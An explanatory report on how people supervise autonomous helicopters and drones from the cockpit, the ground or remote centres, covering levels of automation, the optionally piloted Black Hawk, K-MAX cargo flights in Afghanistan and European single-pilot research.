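# Supervising autonomous aircraft from the cockpit, from the ground and from a remote centre, in firefighting and military missions

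## Where the supervisor sits and what the supervisor decides

An autonomous aircraft has software that can fly it, plan its route and avoid obstacles without anyone touching the controls, which engineers call flight autonomy. Some aircraft also have mission autonomy, which is software that works out how to do the job, such as where and when to drop water on a fire. People still choose the aircraft's task, watch the flight, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the outcome. They may do this from the cockpit, from the ground near the destination, from a distant control centre or from another aircraft. Fire services and armed forces are interested in these aircraft because both have to fly in smoke, in darkness or under fire, where they would rather not send a crew.

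### One load, three places to supervise it from

Pilots can fly an optionally piloted helicopter from on board, or it can fly with nobody on board. Suppose one has to bring supplies to a landing site in a valley, with the load hanging from a hook on a long cable. It must set the load down, open the hook and then land or leave.

With a crew on board, the pilots can do everything by hand. They choose a route through the hills, judge the site through the windscreen, feel the load swing and release it from the hook once it touches the ground. They can also let the software fly and watch it. On test flights, a safety pilot on board monitors the software and takes the controls only if something goes wrong.

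If the cockpit is empty, a ground operator might run the same delivery. A ground operator works near the mission, gives the aircraft tasks, usually on a tablet, and need not be a pilot. A soldier at the landing site marks a point on a map, and the software plans the route and flies it. When the helicopter arrives, the soldier checks that the ground is clear and taps a button to open the hook. Nobody has a better view of the site and of hazards there, such as a loose tarpaulin or a person walking in from the side. But the soldier cannot see the ridge the helicopter crossed on its way, and knows only what the tablet shows about the engines.

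A remote operations centre is a fixed site from which trained staff fly or supervise aircraft that may be far away. Their screens can show the route, the weather, other traffic and the state of the engines, but they see the landing site only through the aircraft's cameras, or hear about it from someone standing there.

A crew on board can act on the controls directly, whereas a ground operator or a remote centre needs a command link, the radio or satellite connection that carries commands to the aircraft and its status back. If that connection fails, which is called lost link, the aircraft may circle, fly home or land, and whoever chose that behaviour before takeoff has in effect already made the decision.

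### Which decisions wait for a person

The supervisor's location does not determine which decisions the supervisor makes. A human is in the loop when the system must wait for a person's decision before taking a specified kind of action. A human is on the loop when the system acts without waiting, while a person watches and can intervene.

Designers could build the hook so that it stays shut until someone at the remote centre, a thousand kilometres away, approves the release, which puts that person in the loop for every drop. During an automatic landing, the software chooses the descent, slows the helicopter and touches down while a pilot on board watches with a hand near the stick, ready to break off. No step requires the pilot's approval, so the pilot is only on the loop despite sitting in the aircraft.

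The same operator can be in the loop for the hook, on the loop for the route, and out of the loop for the small corrections that the software makes many times a second. So saying that an aircraft "has a human in the loop" means little without specifying the action.

Supervision in the loop also fails differently from supervision on the loop. If the command link drops just before delivery, a hook that needs approval stays shut and the aircraft brings the load back. If the supervisor can only veto the release, the hook will still open unless its designers made a working link a condition. An approach lasts minutes, so a supervisor who is watching has time to notice trouble and stop it, but a hook opens in an instant. Watching therefore gives the supervisor hardly any control over acts that are both quick and irreversible, which is the practical case for requiring separate permission for them.

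Much of this vocabulary comes from arguments about weapons, where the decision is which target to attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, classes weapons as "human in the loop" if they engage only targets that a human operator has selected. These include certain "fire and forget" guided missiles, which nobody needs to steer after launch. In the *Defense Primer* (2024), operators of "human on the loop" weapons can monitor an engagement and halt it. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts these operator-supervised weapons as autonomous even though the operator can override them. The Department of Defense's policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both crewed and remotely operated armed platforms,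 so the operator's location does not determine how a weapon is classed.

People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the various terms for autonomous weapons as routinely conflated. A bill that three members of the US House introduced in July 2026 would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The "or" means that oversight alone would be enough, and oversight in its ordinary sense does not necessarily make the weapon wait for a person's approval.

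### Steering from afar and supervising from afar

In remote piloting, a person who is not on board steers the aircraft continuously. In remote supervision, that person instead sets goals for the aircraft, watches it and steps in when needed. Staff at a remote operations centre may do both on one flight.

Much of the theory of supervision comes from research on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms under different degrees of automation. *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* (Brooks and Sheridan) describes a robot arm system called SUPERMAN, in which the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the computer handled the well-defined ones. In one example program, the operator placed the gripper on a nut and recorded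 the position. The computer then gripped the nut, turned it and pulled. If the force on the arm exceeded a set value, which meant the nut was still on the bolt, the program repeated these steps. The operator could interrupt at any point by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button. The same kind of supervision is possible out of the water and at close range, as when an airline pilot enters a route into an autopilot half a metre away and watches it fly.

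Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, make finer distinctions for driverless road vehicles. They separate remote monitoring, where the person only receives information from the vehicle; remote assistance, where the person helps with a decision but the vehicle drives; and remote driving, where the person controls steering and throttle. Remote supervision of an aircraft covers monitoring and assistance. In their experiment, 23 people guided between one and four simulated cars at a time through road works. The cars handled speed and collision avoidance, while the participants supplied the path by drawing it with the mouse, placing points, or picking one of several paths offered by the software. They preferred picking, and they resolved the fewest requests when drawing. The experiment deliberately left out radio delay, and a car can wait at road works while an aircraft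 short of fuel cannot wait, so the results provide little evidence of how a control room for aircraft would perform. They are relevant to the design of the tablet, because they suggest that marking a landing point and choosing one from a list are rather different tasks.

### Five jobs, possibly five people

A flight involves steering, navigating, choosing the task, permitting any irreversible act, and bearing legal responsibility. The lone pilot of a small private aeroplane usually does all five. On the supply flight, a remote pilot might steer during takeoff from a crowded base while a colleague approves a route around a storm. A supply officer has already decided that this valley gets its load before the next one, and the soldier at the site gives permission to open the hook. The pilot in command, who is legally responsible for the flight and its safety, could be any of these people or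 somebody else. At a wildfire, the incident commander, the fire officer in charge of the whole response, may choose the task without ever operating the aircraft.

Control rooms can divide the work further. Colley and colleagues describe a proposal for driverless vehicles in which a coordinator keeps an overview of all incidents, driving operators control single vehicles, and system operators manage a fleet. Software can steer and navigate, and with mission autonomy it can also help choose the task, but this does not automatically make it responsible for that work. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the software company MSBAI, reports that air traffic controllers remained responsible for keeping aircraft apart when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) fielded an airspace management system using artificial intelligence in September 2026.

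The law sometimes limits where a drone's crew can work. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that under Part 107, the current US rules for most commercial drones, a pilot or a network of observers must keep the drone in sight for the whole flight unless the operator has a waiver. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would relax this requirement for routine flights beyond visual range. It would also divide the traditional duties of a pilot in command between two roles. An operations supervisor would have final authority over, and direct responsibility for, the safe operation of all the aircraft, while a flight coordinator would have "tactical oversight" of the aircraft in flight. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 explained* likens the flight coordinator to a traditional pilot in command.

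Neither person would need an FAA pilot certificate, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Landmark proposed rule may open American skies to expanded commercial drone deployments*. AirData's *Part 108*, a vendor's guide, describes a shift of responsibility from the individual pilot to the operating organisation. The guide gives a weight limit of 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), which would exclude a transport helicopter such as the Black Hawk. These details may have changed since the proposal. The FAA sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026, and Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that its contents were not yet public.

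### Levels of automation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human formerly carried out. The definition applies to individual functions, and an aircraft has many. According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

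Their scale has ten steps. The version below uses later authors' shortened wording and applies it to the choice of a landing point.

| Level | How the helicopter gets its landing point |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person finds and chooses the point without help. |
| 2 | The computer lists the possible points and the person chooses. |
| 3 | The computer narrows the list to a few and the person chooses. |
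| 4 | The computer suggests one point and the person decides what to do with it. |
| 5 | The computer suggests one point and flies there if the person approves. |
| 6 | The computer flies to its chosen point unless the person vetoes it within a set time. |
| 7 | The computer flies there and then always informs the person. |
| 8 | The computer flies there and informs the person only on request. |
| 9 | The computer flies there and itself determines whether to inform the person. |
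| 10 | The computer chooses and acts, ignoring the person. |

Up to level 5, a person has to decide before anything is done, and is therefore in the loop. At level 6, the software waits for a fixed time before acting, and the person has only as much control as that delay allows. From level 7 upwards, a person can intervene only if they learn of the action in time to stop the rest of it. The path-picking that participants preferred in the road works experiment is at about level 2 or 3. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* reports criticism that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, and replies that the original work was never meant to give any.

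A bigger limitation is that the ten rows describe a single decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each stage can have its own level. On the supply flight, a laser scanner might survey the valley floor without any request, and software might rank the flat places it finds. The soldier then has to approve one of them before the software lands the helicopter unaided. Every stage except choosing the action is highly automated. A single number for the aircraft would not show at which stage a person can still refuse, and it would leave out the hook, which needs its own level.

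Some experimental evidence favours having the computer locate and identify the target while the pilot keeps control of weapon release. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots did a tracking task by hand in a simulator while the level of targeting automation varied. Tracking was least accurate when targeting was also manual, and pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under this partial automation than under full automation. The paper concludes that performance alone justifies leaving the release decision to pilots. A sample of twelve is weak support for a design rule, but the result is evidence against the idea that a person in the loop only slows the system down.

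### Taking over

Takeover is the moment when a person assumes control from the automation. The SUPERMAN software had a separate state for it, because the operator's control arm and the remote arm could be in different positions when control passed between them. Similarly, a supervisor's understanding of the flight can differ from what the aircraft is actually doing, and the supervisor must work out what it is doing before correcting it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the new supervisory jobs as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", a combination that prepares people poorly for a sudden emergency.

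*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty people did simulated control tasks with automation that sometimes failed. While the automation worked, they benefited most from having it carry out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered worse. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and raised awareness of the situation, but improved performance only slightly. A laboratory task cannot establish whether the same holds for aircraft. If it does, automating the actions helps the supervisor most on a normal flight but leaves them least ready to recover when the automation fails.

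A pilot on board faces this problem as much as a remote operator does, but the remote operator must also deal with the delay of the command link. Colley and colleagues cite earlier researchers who judged it unsafe to make a remote driver take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds. Supervising several aircraft is harder still, because an operator who has to take over one of four helicopters may leave the other three flying unwatched. The number of aircraft one person can supervise with acceptable performance is called the span of control.

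## An optionally piloted Black Hawk with its crew on board

An experimental version of the Black Hawk, a US Army transport helicopter, can fly with two pilots, one or none, which makes it useful for examining whether a crew on board is the safest form of supervision. An onboard crew seems safest because it does not depend on a command link and is already at the controls if the automation fails.

### Emptying the cockpit

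DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, originally intended its Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) project for crewed aircraft. It wanted a removable kit that would automate much of the flying in existing aircraft, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026). Two companies worked on the idea from 2014. Aurora Flight Sciences put a physical robot in the cockpit of a light aeroplane, while Sikorsky, the Lockheed Martin company that makes the Black Hawk, connected computers to the aircraft's own controls. Sikorsky had been testing its system, MATRIX, in a converted S-76B commercial helicopter since 2013. DARPA continued with Sikorsky alone in January 2017, according to The War Zone's *Army Chopper Pilots Fly With Digital Co-Pilot That Could Revolutionize Flight*.

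Army pilots flew the S-76B for the first time in October 2018, at Fort Eustis in Virginia. One pilot had first used the tablet and the new control sticks three days earlier, according to DARPA (2018). Igor Cherepinsky, a Sikorsky director, said in Breaking Defense's *DARPA, Army Test Optionally Manned Helicopter (It's Not A.I.)* (2018) that a non-pilot with 45 minutes of training had operated the helicopter for almost an hour. The flights are evidence that people learn the controls quickly, but because trained test pilots were on board, they don't show that a novice would be safe alone with the controls.

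Sikorsky's converted UH-60A Black Hawk first flew with electronic flight controls on 29 May 2019, and Lockheed Martin (2019) expected it to fly without pilots in 2020. DARPA's *ALIAS equipped Black Hawk helicopter completes first uninhabited flight* (2022) reports that it first did so on 5 February 2022 at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. Lockheed Martin's *Safe, Reliable, and Uninhabited* (2022) describes a pilot flipping a cockpit switch from two pilots to zero, climbing out and walking across the runway. The helicopter then ran its pre-flight checks, started its engines and flew for 30 minutes before landing and shutting itself down. It flew empty again two days later.

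The helicopter flew on a clear morning while software fed its flight computer simulated readings of buildings in an imaginary city. The system also responded to simulated failures, according to DARPA (2026). So the aircraft could fly and replan its route with nobody on board. The flight did not show whether its sensors would have detected a real tower, although Lockheed Martin had claimed that ability for the S-76B in 2018.

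In October 2024 DARPA awarded Sikorsky $6 million to install MATRIX in a newer Army-owned Black Hawk, the UH-60MX. According to Lockheed Martin's *DARPA Taps Sikorsky to Add Autonomy to U.S. Army-Owned Black Hawk Helicopter* (2024), it would be "a near-exact copy" of the company's own test aircraft. The Army accepted the helicopter in March 2026. Army test pilots and engineers are to fly this single experimental aircraft on realistic missions, both under control from the ground and on its own. An Army general told Defense Daily, in *Army's Work With H-60Mx Black Hawk To Inform Bringing Autonomy To MV-75*, that the work would also help to automate a future tiltrotor aircraft. Sikorsky's general manager, Rich Benton, told the same outlet that he did not necessarily foresee "a world where all Black Hawks are flying autonomously". Sikorsky's competitors for the conversion work include the start-up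 Skyryse, which has flown a Black Hawk with its own automated controls under a research agreement with the Army, as Warwick reports in *Skyryse Flies Automated Black Hawk Helicopter*.

In April 2026 Lockheed Martin reported that two Black Hawks had completed a "side-by-side fully autonomous flight". Its *When Autonomy Flies the Mission* (2026) gives neither the distance between the helicopters nor the number of people on board. Both matter because a safety pilot has very little time to act when another helicopter is close. Without these details, readers cannot verify the company's claim that autonomous formations are now a "flight-ready reality".

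MATRIX has more than 1,000 flight hours, according to the same account. Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating MATRIX Flight Autonomy to the U.S. Marine Corps* (2025) reports that the converted UH-60A had flown over 700 autonomous hours by August 2025. Neither total comes with a count of how often a safety pilot had to take over, which would be a better measure of how much the system still needs a crew.

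### How a pilot hands over the flying and takes it back

In an ordinary Black Hawk, mechanical linkages carry the pilot's movements from the cockpit towards the rotors. In a fly-by-wire helicopter, sensors measure those movements, and computers send electrical commands to the actuators that change the angle of the blades. Autonomy software can send its commands by the same route. The computers have "full authority" when they can move the controls through their whole range instead of only making small corrections.

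*What is it like to fly a helicopter with a tablet?* (Adams, 2019) gives the clearest description of what the pilot does. Adams, a journalist with no helicopter experience, flew the S-76B for half an hour beside Sikorsky's test pilot Mark Ward. On a tablet strapped to his knee, he could load a stored flight plan, set a speed, height and direction, or touch a point on a moving map and leave the route and approach to the computer. He then tapped "execute", and a few seconds later the helicopter rose into a hover at 60 feet. He could also steer with two small sticks (inceptors). He pushed one in the direction he wanted to go, and the computer worked out the movements of the rotor and engine controls. When he let go, the helicopter steadied itself. Only taxiing was still fully manual.

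During the flight, cameras, laser scanners and radar sensed the surroundings. Adams watched results appear on the map as the laser scanner searched for obstacles and places to land. Meanwhile, the computer calculated an approach to each landing place in case the crew needed one.

Sikorsky chose deterministic software, which always produces the same output from the same input. Cherepinsky's team avoided machine learning because engineers find it much harder to predict and certify. Deterministic software can still be wrong. If the scanner misses a wire, the software will plan the same path through it every time, so somebody has to see the wire. Lockheed Martin claimed that the S-76B could detect wires, but The War Zone's *Pilot-Optional UH-60 Black Hawk Put To The Test In U.S. Military Exercise* describes the Black Hawk as having only "a degree of" automated obstacle avoidance.

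A pilot overrides the S-76B's software by moving the ordinary flight controls. When the pilot lets go, the software either resumes the planned mission or holds the latest heading and attitude. The Black Hawk's lead test pilot said in 2022 that crews would be able to change between piloted and autonomous flight with "the literal flip of a switch".

Breaking Defense reported that MATRIX also monitors the crew during manual flight and can take over if they are about to crash. Sikorsky hopes this will prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot's override and the software's could conflict, for instance if the software wrongly predicts a crash while a pilot is steering into a tight landing site. Neither Breaking Defense nor Adams explains whose command would then prevail.

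A pilot's ability to take over is further limited in the Black Hawk. The S-76B kept its original systems so that the crew could take direct control, but Defence Online (2019) reported that the Black Hawk conversion completely removed the mechanical flight controls. A pilot on board can still overrule a bad route, but because the pilot's commands pass through the electronics, the pilot could not help if the electronics failed completely.

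While the system flies, the crew still has to talk to controllers and troops, look for hazards that the sensors have missed and judge whether the plan makes sense. On the flight in Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Fly OPV Black Hawk With Supervised Autonomy* (2021), Ward commanded the Black Hawk from on board with only a tablet, and a safety pilot accompanied him. Safety pilots also sat in the cockpit during the remotely commanded demonstration in Lockheed Martin's *Command an Autonomous Black Hawk Helicopter from 300 Miles Away*, although the helicopter flew without their input.

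Pilots and software can also swap these jobs. When Sikorsky demonstrated the system to the US Marine Corps in 2025, military pilots flew a simulator by hand with MATRIX as a virtual co-pilot. They changed their route during the flight and tried landings in brownout, when dust thrown up by the rotor hides the ground. Flying this way reduces the pilots' workload less, but keeps them involved in the flying.

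### Losing track of an aircraft that flies itself

Adams found the handovers effortless and described them as switching between "brain-on and brain-off". But Ward was mostly demonstrating them in an aircraft that was working properly. After a real failure, a pilot who has only been watching may struggle to take over.

Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, studied it with a navigation task that an expert system, a program with specialist knowledge, had partly or wholly automated. When the expert system failed, the people with a poorer grasp of the situation were also slower to make decisions. How much they lost track depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that they most likely lost track because they had changed from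 active to passive processing. Choosing a route requires people to work out where they are, which they can skip when they watch a program choose it.

They also listed other possible causes, which could occur in a helicopter. A pilot who has watched fifty good automatic landings may become complacent and check the next one less carefully. Manual skills fade without practice. A pilot who isn't holding the stick also gets different feedback, and may not feel the helicopter responding sluggishly before a warning appears.

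Working controls help a crew only if it notices that it needs to use them. Endsley's lecture slides on automation list the crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to set a slope of 3.3 degrees. They were on board and could have corrected the descent if they had recognised the problem.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments to find out whether such effects grow with the degree of automation. Its measure, based on the stages and levels of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, counts both later stages and higher levels as more automation. According to Johnson (2025), higher degrees improved routine performance and reduced workload but worsened people's awareness and their recovery from failures. By the study's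 measure, MATRIX is highly automated because it can plan a route, fly it and land.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so more experiments on simple tasks would not solve the problem. If they are right, the Army cannot use the 18 experiments to predict how badly a Black Hawk crew would recover from a failure, but it has no reason to expect a good recovery either. To find out, the Army would have to surprise ordinary crews with failures in a realistic simulator. Test flights are a poor substitute because a safety pilot knows the test plan, expects trouble and often flies for only half an hour, while an ordinary crew may be on its fifth delivery of the night.

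### Europe's study of one pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers had proposed letting one airline pilot sleep during part of the cruise while the other flew alone, which they call extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). In single-pilot operations (SiPO), there would be only one pilot on board for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on both. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concentrates on whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots on duty.

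The researchers set out how a normal crew handles situations ranging from an engine failure to an unruly passenger, then considered each one with a single pilot at the controls. They drew on published research, interviews with industry and a large survey, and ran two experiments with pilots in realistic simulators, one of an Airbus A320 and one of an A350. In the concept they tested, the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up properly and be briefed.

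Flying alone in the A320 experiment was tiring even though there was little to do. During the solo period, 80% of crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower and said they were bored throughout. A system that reduces a pilot's workload can therefore leave the pilot less fit to supervise it.

A second pilot also notices when the first is unwell. In an earlier simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and 90 seconds on average. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Eye trackers can detect drowsiness, but sunglasses or changing light may stop them working. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but might overlook one who was awake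 but confused.

Cross-checking was also hard to replace. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot who was alone at the controls made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. It went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no technology or procedure that would make up for the missing colleague in general.

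The results on takeover were more encouraging, though hard to interpret. Crews dealt with an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did in normal operations, but the resting pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire started, and the experiment had few participants. Crews also said they had difficulty coming together as a team again. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, and most pilots in the A350 experiment found it hard to stay out of the work for a fixed recovery period.

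Rutten and colleagues concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" could not currently be demonstrated, which is a weaker claim than saying that eMCO is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given them details of several systems meant to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. EASA likewise took the current cockpit as its reference. It decided to develop and evaluate new cockpit technology in two-pilot operations first, and AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported the decision as a pause.

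The manufacturers argue that cockpits already automate much of the cruise, and that better systems, procedures and training can make up for the absent pilot. They can fairly object that the study judged today's cockpits and not the ones they propose, but sharing details of their proposals would have strengthened that objection. Airbus was expected to continue its research, according to AFM's *European regulator halts single-pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025). The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told FLYER that the key finding "could not be clearer". In an earlier position paper, it had warned that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. The manufacturers have a commercial stake in selling the aircraft, and the association has one in its members' jobs.

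Some of these findings matter little for a helicopter. Black Hawk pilots do not take turns sleeping during a flight, so sleep inertia is mostly irrelevant, and shorter flights should produce less boredom. The loss of cross-checking and the risk of incapacitation both apply directly to a Black Hawk with one pilot. MATRIX may help with incapacitation because it can land the helicopter without a pilot, but it would first have to detect the problem. If it yields to the pilot's control inputs, as it did in the S-76B, a confused pilot who kept moving the stick would keep overriding it.

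There is also much less time to react near the ground. At 60 metres per second, or about 120 knots, a helicopter covers 5.4 kilometres in the 90 seconds that a colleague needed on average to notice a subtle incapacity. An airliner in level cruise can usually stay safe for that long, but a helicopter flying below the ridges may not. On the other hand, an army may not need a passenger airline's level of safety if the alternative is to send a truck convoy along a mined road. The European result is therefore a reason to test one-pilot Black Hawks for these weaknesses, but not enough by itself to rule the aircraft out.

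### What people on board can do, and what they risk

In one demonstration, Sikorsky and DARPA loaded a manikin into a Black Hawk with no crew. A tablet beside the manikin's head sent the simulated patient's condition to a ground station, as shown in Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Demonstrate Future Battlefield Logistics Missions with Autonomous Utility Helicopter*. With a real casualty, a doctor might see from those readings that the patient had stopped breathing, but clearing the airway would require a medic on board, who need not be a pilot. A hoist rescue also needs someone at the door to watch the cable and help the casualty inside. According to Breaking Defense's 2018 account, at least one pilot would be aboard any flight with passengers or into a combat zone.

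People on board can also notice faults that the sensors miss. Rutten and colleagues list noise, vibration and smoke among the signs of a failing engine, and a burning smell may be the only sign of a fire. Pilots look for the source by switching off parts of the electrical or air-conditioning system and checking whether the smell or smoke changes. Engineers can fit smoke detectors and vibration sensors, but these cover only the places and faults they anticipated. In an empty helicopter, the search would fall to software or to a remote supervisor who could not smell anything.

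But everyone on board can die in a crash or under fire. Benton argues that autonomy gives "a safer outcome" than "putting lives in harm's way". He sells the system, but his point is hard to dispute for cargo flights, where the pilots may be the only people in danger. Sikorsky is also developing the U-Hawk, a version of the Black Hawk with no cockpit.

Whether pilots make a flight safer depends on how many other people are on board and how many crashes the pilots prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helicopter without pilots would crash twice in 10,000 flights and that two pilots would halve this. On cargo flights, they would save one helicopter, but two people would be in the one that still crashed. With a total of four casualties and medics on board, eight people would be in crashes without the pilots and six with them. Pilots would reduce the number of people in crashes whenever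 the helicopter carried more than two others. If they prevented only one crash in ten, it would have to carry more than 18 others, which a Black Hawk normally doesn't have the seats for. This calculation leaves out people on the ground, but it shows how much the case for keeping pilots on board depends on their ability to take over in time.

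## Cargo helicopters commanded by soldiers on the ground

From 2011 to 2014, the US Marine Corps used an uncrewed helicopter, the Kaman K-MAX, to carry supplies to outposts in Afghanistan. Marines supervised the flights from both ends of the route. The flights began about ten years before a Black Hawk first flew without a crew. In August 2025, a National Guard sergeant used a tablet to give similar jobs to a Black Hawk during an exercise in Michigan. The Black Hawk's software is newer and does more, but the K-MAX flights are better evidence about supervision from the ground because nobody was on board to save the helicopter when its supervisors made a mistake.

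### Supplying outposts in Afghanistan

Kaman designed the K-MAX to carry loads on a hook under the fuselage, and it can lift more than its own empty weight. Kaman and Lockheed Martin converted the piloted version to fly without anyone on board. Al Defaiya's *US Marine Corps to Deploy K-MAX UAS* (2012) reports that the Marine Corps had asked for such an aircraft in 2010, through an urgent request procedure, because roadside bombs were killing troops in supply convoys. The Marine Corps wanted 6,000 pounds (2,700 kilograms) of cargo delivered per day. Shephard Media's *USMC to deploy K-Max to Afghanistan* reports that the Navy's operational test force confirmed before the deployment that the K-MAX exceeded this figure.

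The first delivery in a combat zone took place on 17 December 2011. The helicopter carried about 3,500 pounds of food and supplies from Camp Dwyer to Combat Outpost Payne, and the job took an hour and a half, according to Boling (2011), in *Unmanned helicopter makes first delivery for Marines in Afghanistan*.

According to JustHelicopters, officers served as mission commanders and enlisted Marines as air vehicle operators. Lockheed Martin employees deployed with them, and a team photograph showed around a dozen civilian contractors with fewer than ten Marines. Before each flight, a controller at the main base planned the route on a rugged laptop and loaded it into the helicopter's mission computer. The K-MAX then followed GPS waypoints, almost always at night. Near the forward base, Marines spotted it with night-vision goggles, formally took control from the main base and guided it in with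 a hand controller, according to FlightGlobal. The autopilot worked the flight controls and kept the helicopter balanced throughout, so the Marine with the hand controller only had to direct where it went.

FlightGlobal reports that the helicopter took off by itself, but the 1st Marine Logistics Group says an operator controlled takeoff and landing while the aircraft flew the route and hovered on its own. The procedure may have varied between flights.

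The operator at the receiving end could belong to the unit that needed the supplies. When the K-MAX flew to a patrol base in Nawa district in March 2012, one of the "external operators" was Sergeant Trevor Scarberry, who served with an infantry battalion (Merkley, 2012, *Unmanned aircraft makes first patrol base resupply in Nawa district*).

In May 2012 the Marines also began attaching cargo to the K-MAX while it hovered, which nobody had tried before with the uncrewed version, according to *Marines get ‘hot hookup,’ pioneer new technique* (Tourtelot, 2012). Sergeant Brianna Conte, who led one of the teams, told the U.S. Marine Corps that she was used to having pilots and crew chiefs to look up to when she worked underneath a helicopter. With the K-MAX, she relied on the operator and a spotter, "who are our eyes". Removing the crew therefore created a job on the ground, because somebody still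 had to watch the aircraft for the people below it. Attaching cargo in the hover allowed the K-MAX to carry loads back from the outposts as well as out to them.

By August 2012 the two helicopters had flown 485 sorties in 525 hours and lifted more than 1.6 million pounds, according to Al Defaiya. They averaged about 3,300 pounds and a little over an hour per sortie, and roughly 7,000 pounds a day from the first delivery, comfortably above the requirement. Defense Industry Daily's *Unmanned Hellos* records that the military kept extending the deployment, which it had planned to end in June. The sortie and cargo totals come without a count of missed or abandoned deliveries, but the military was presumably getting its supplies if it kept extending the trial.

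### The crash of June 2013

On 5 June 2013 a K-MAX crashed near Camp Leatherneck while delivering cargo. Captain Matthew Beers, a Marine spokesman, said that it had been in autonomous mode and flying "without the input of a UAV pilot" (Roth, 2013, *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan*). The investigators did not conclude that the software alone was at fault, although this first statement could suggest that it was.

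The helicopter met an unforecast tailwind as it approached the landing zone with 2,000 pounds of supplies slung underneath, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 156603* (2013), which users compiled from press reports. Helicopter pilots prefer to approach into the wind. A helicopter with a tailwind moves faster over the ground, so it has more speed to lose before it can hover, and it needs more power as it slows down. A load on a long sling makes this harder because it can keep swinging when the helicopter brakes.

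The Washington Post later obtained the investigation report through a freedom of information request. According to the summary in Lexington Park Leader's *K-MAX Crash Details*, the investigators found that the crash was preventable and that the ground-based pilots had reacted too slowly to the unexpected wind. They also found that others on the ground should have supplied an updated weather report and warned the pilots that the helicopter was out of control.

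The first chance to intervene therefore came before the approach began. With an up-to-date wind report, the operators could have delayed the delivery or brought the helicopter in from another direction. They could also have taken over when the tailwind first disturbed the approach, and a warning from the ground might have prompted them to do so. The published summaries give no times, so it is unclear how long the operators had to act. If they had only a few seconds, it is somewhat unfair to blame their reactions, and the missing weather report matters much more.

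Beers's statement is compatible with the investigators' findings. Nobody was steering the helicopter, but the operators were on the loop for the approach. The criticism of the missing warning implies that some of the people who could see the trouble could not correct it. Any system with an operator at each end of the route, including the newer ones, can have this problem. A radio call takes time, and the caller has to know who has control.

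The crash destroyed an $11.1 million helicopter but killed no crew, because none were aboard. A pilot on board could have broken off the approach without waiting for a call, but would have been in the crash if the attempt had failed.

### Three jobs at Northern Strike

In August 2025 Sikorsky brought its converted UH-60A Black Hawk to Northern Strike 25-2, one of a series of military exercises that the Michigan National Guard hosts at Camp Grayling. Sikorsky took part with DARPA and the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, the Pentagon body concerned with rescuing isolated troops. The main operator, a National Guard sergeant first class whom Sikorsky has not named, was not an aviator and had trained on the system for less than an hour. According to Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025), he was the first soldier to plan, command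 and carry out missions with this aircraft independently.

As on Sikorsky's earlier flights, the operator uses the tablet to set a route or order a hover, and MATRIX flies the helicopter. The War Zone reports that one touch starts the helicopter and another shuts it down, and that it does not need constant contact with the operator.

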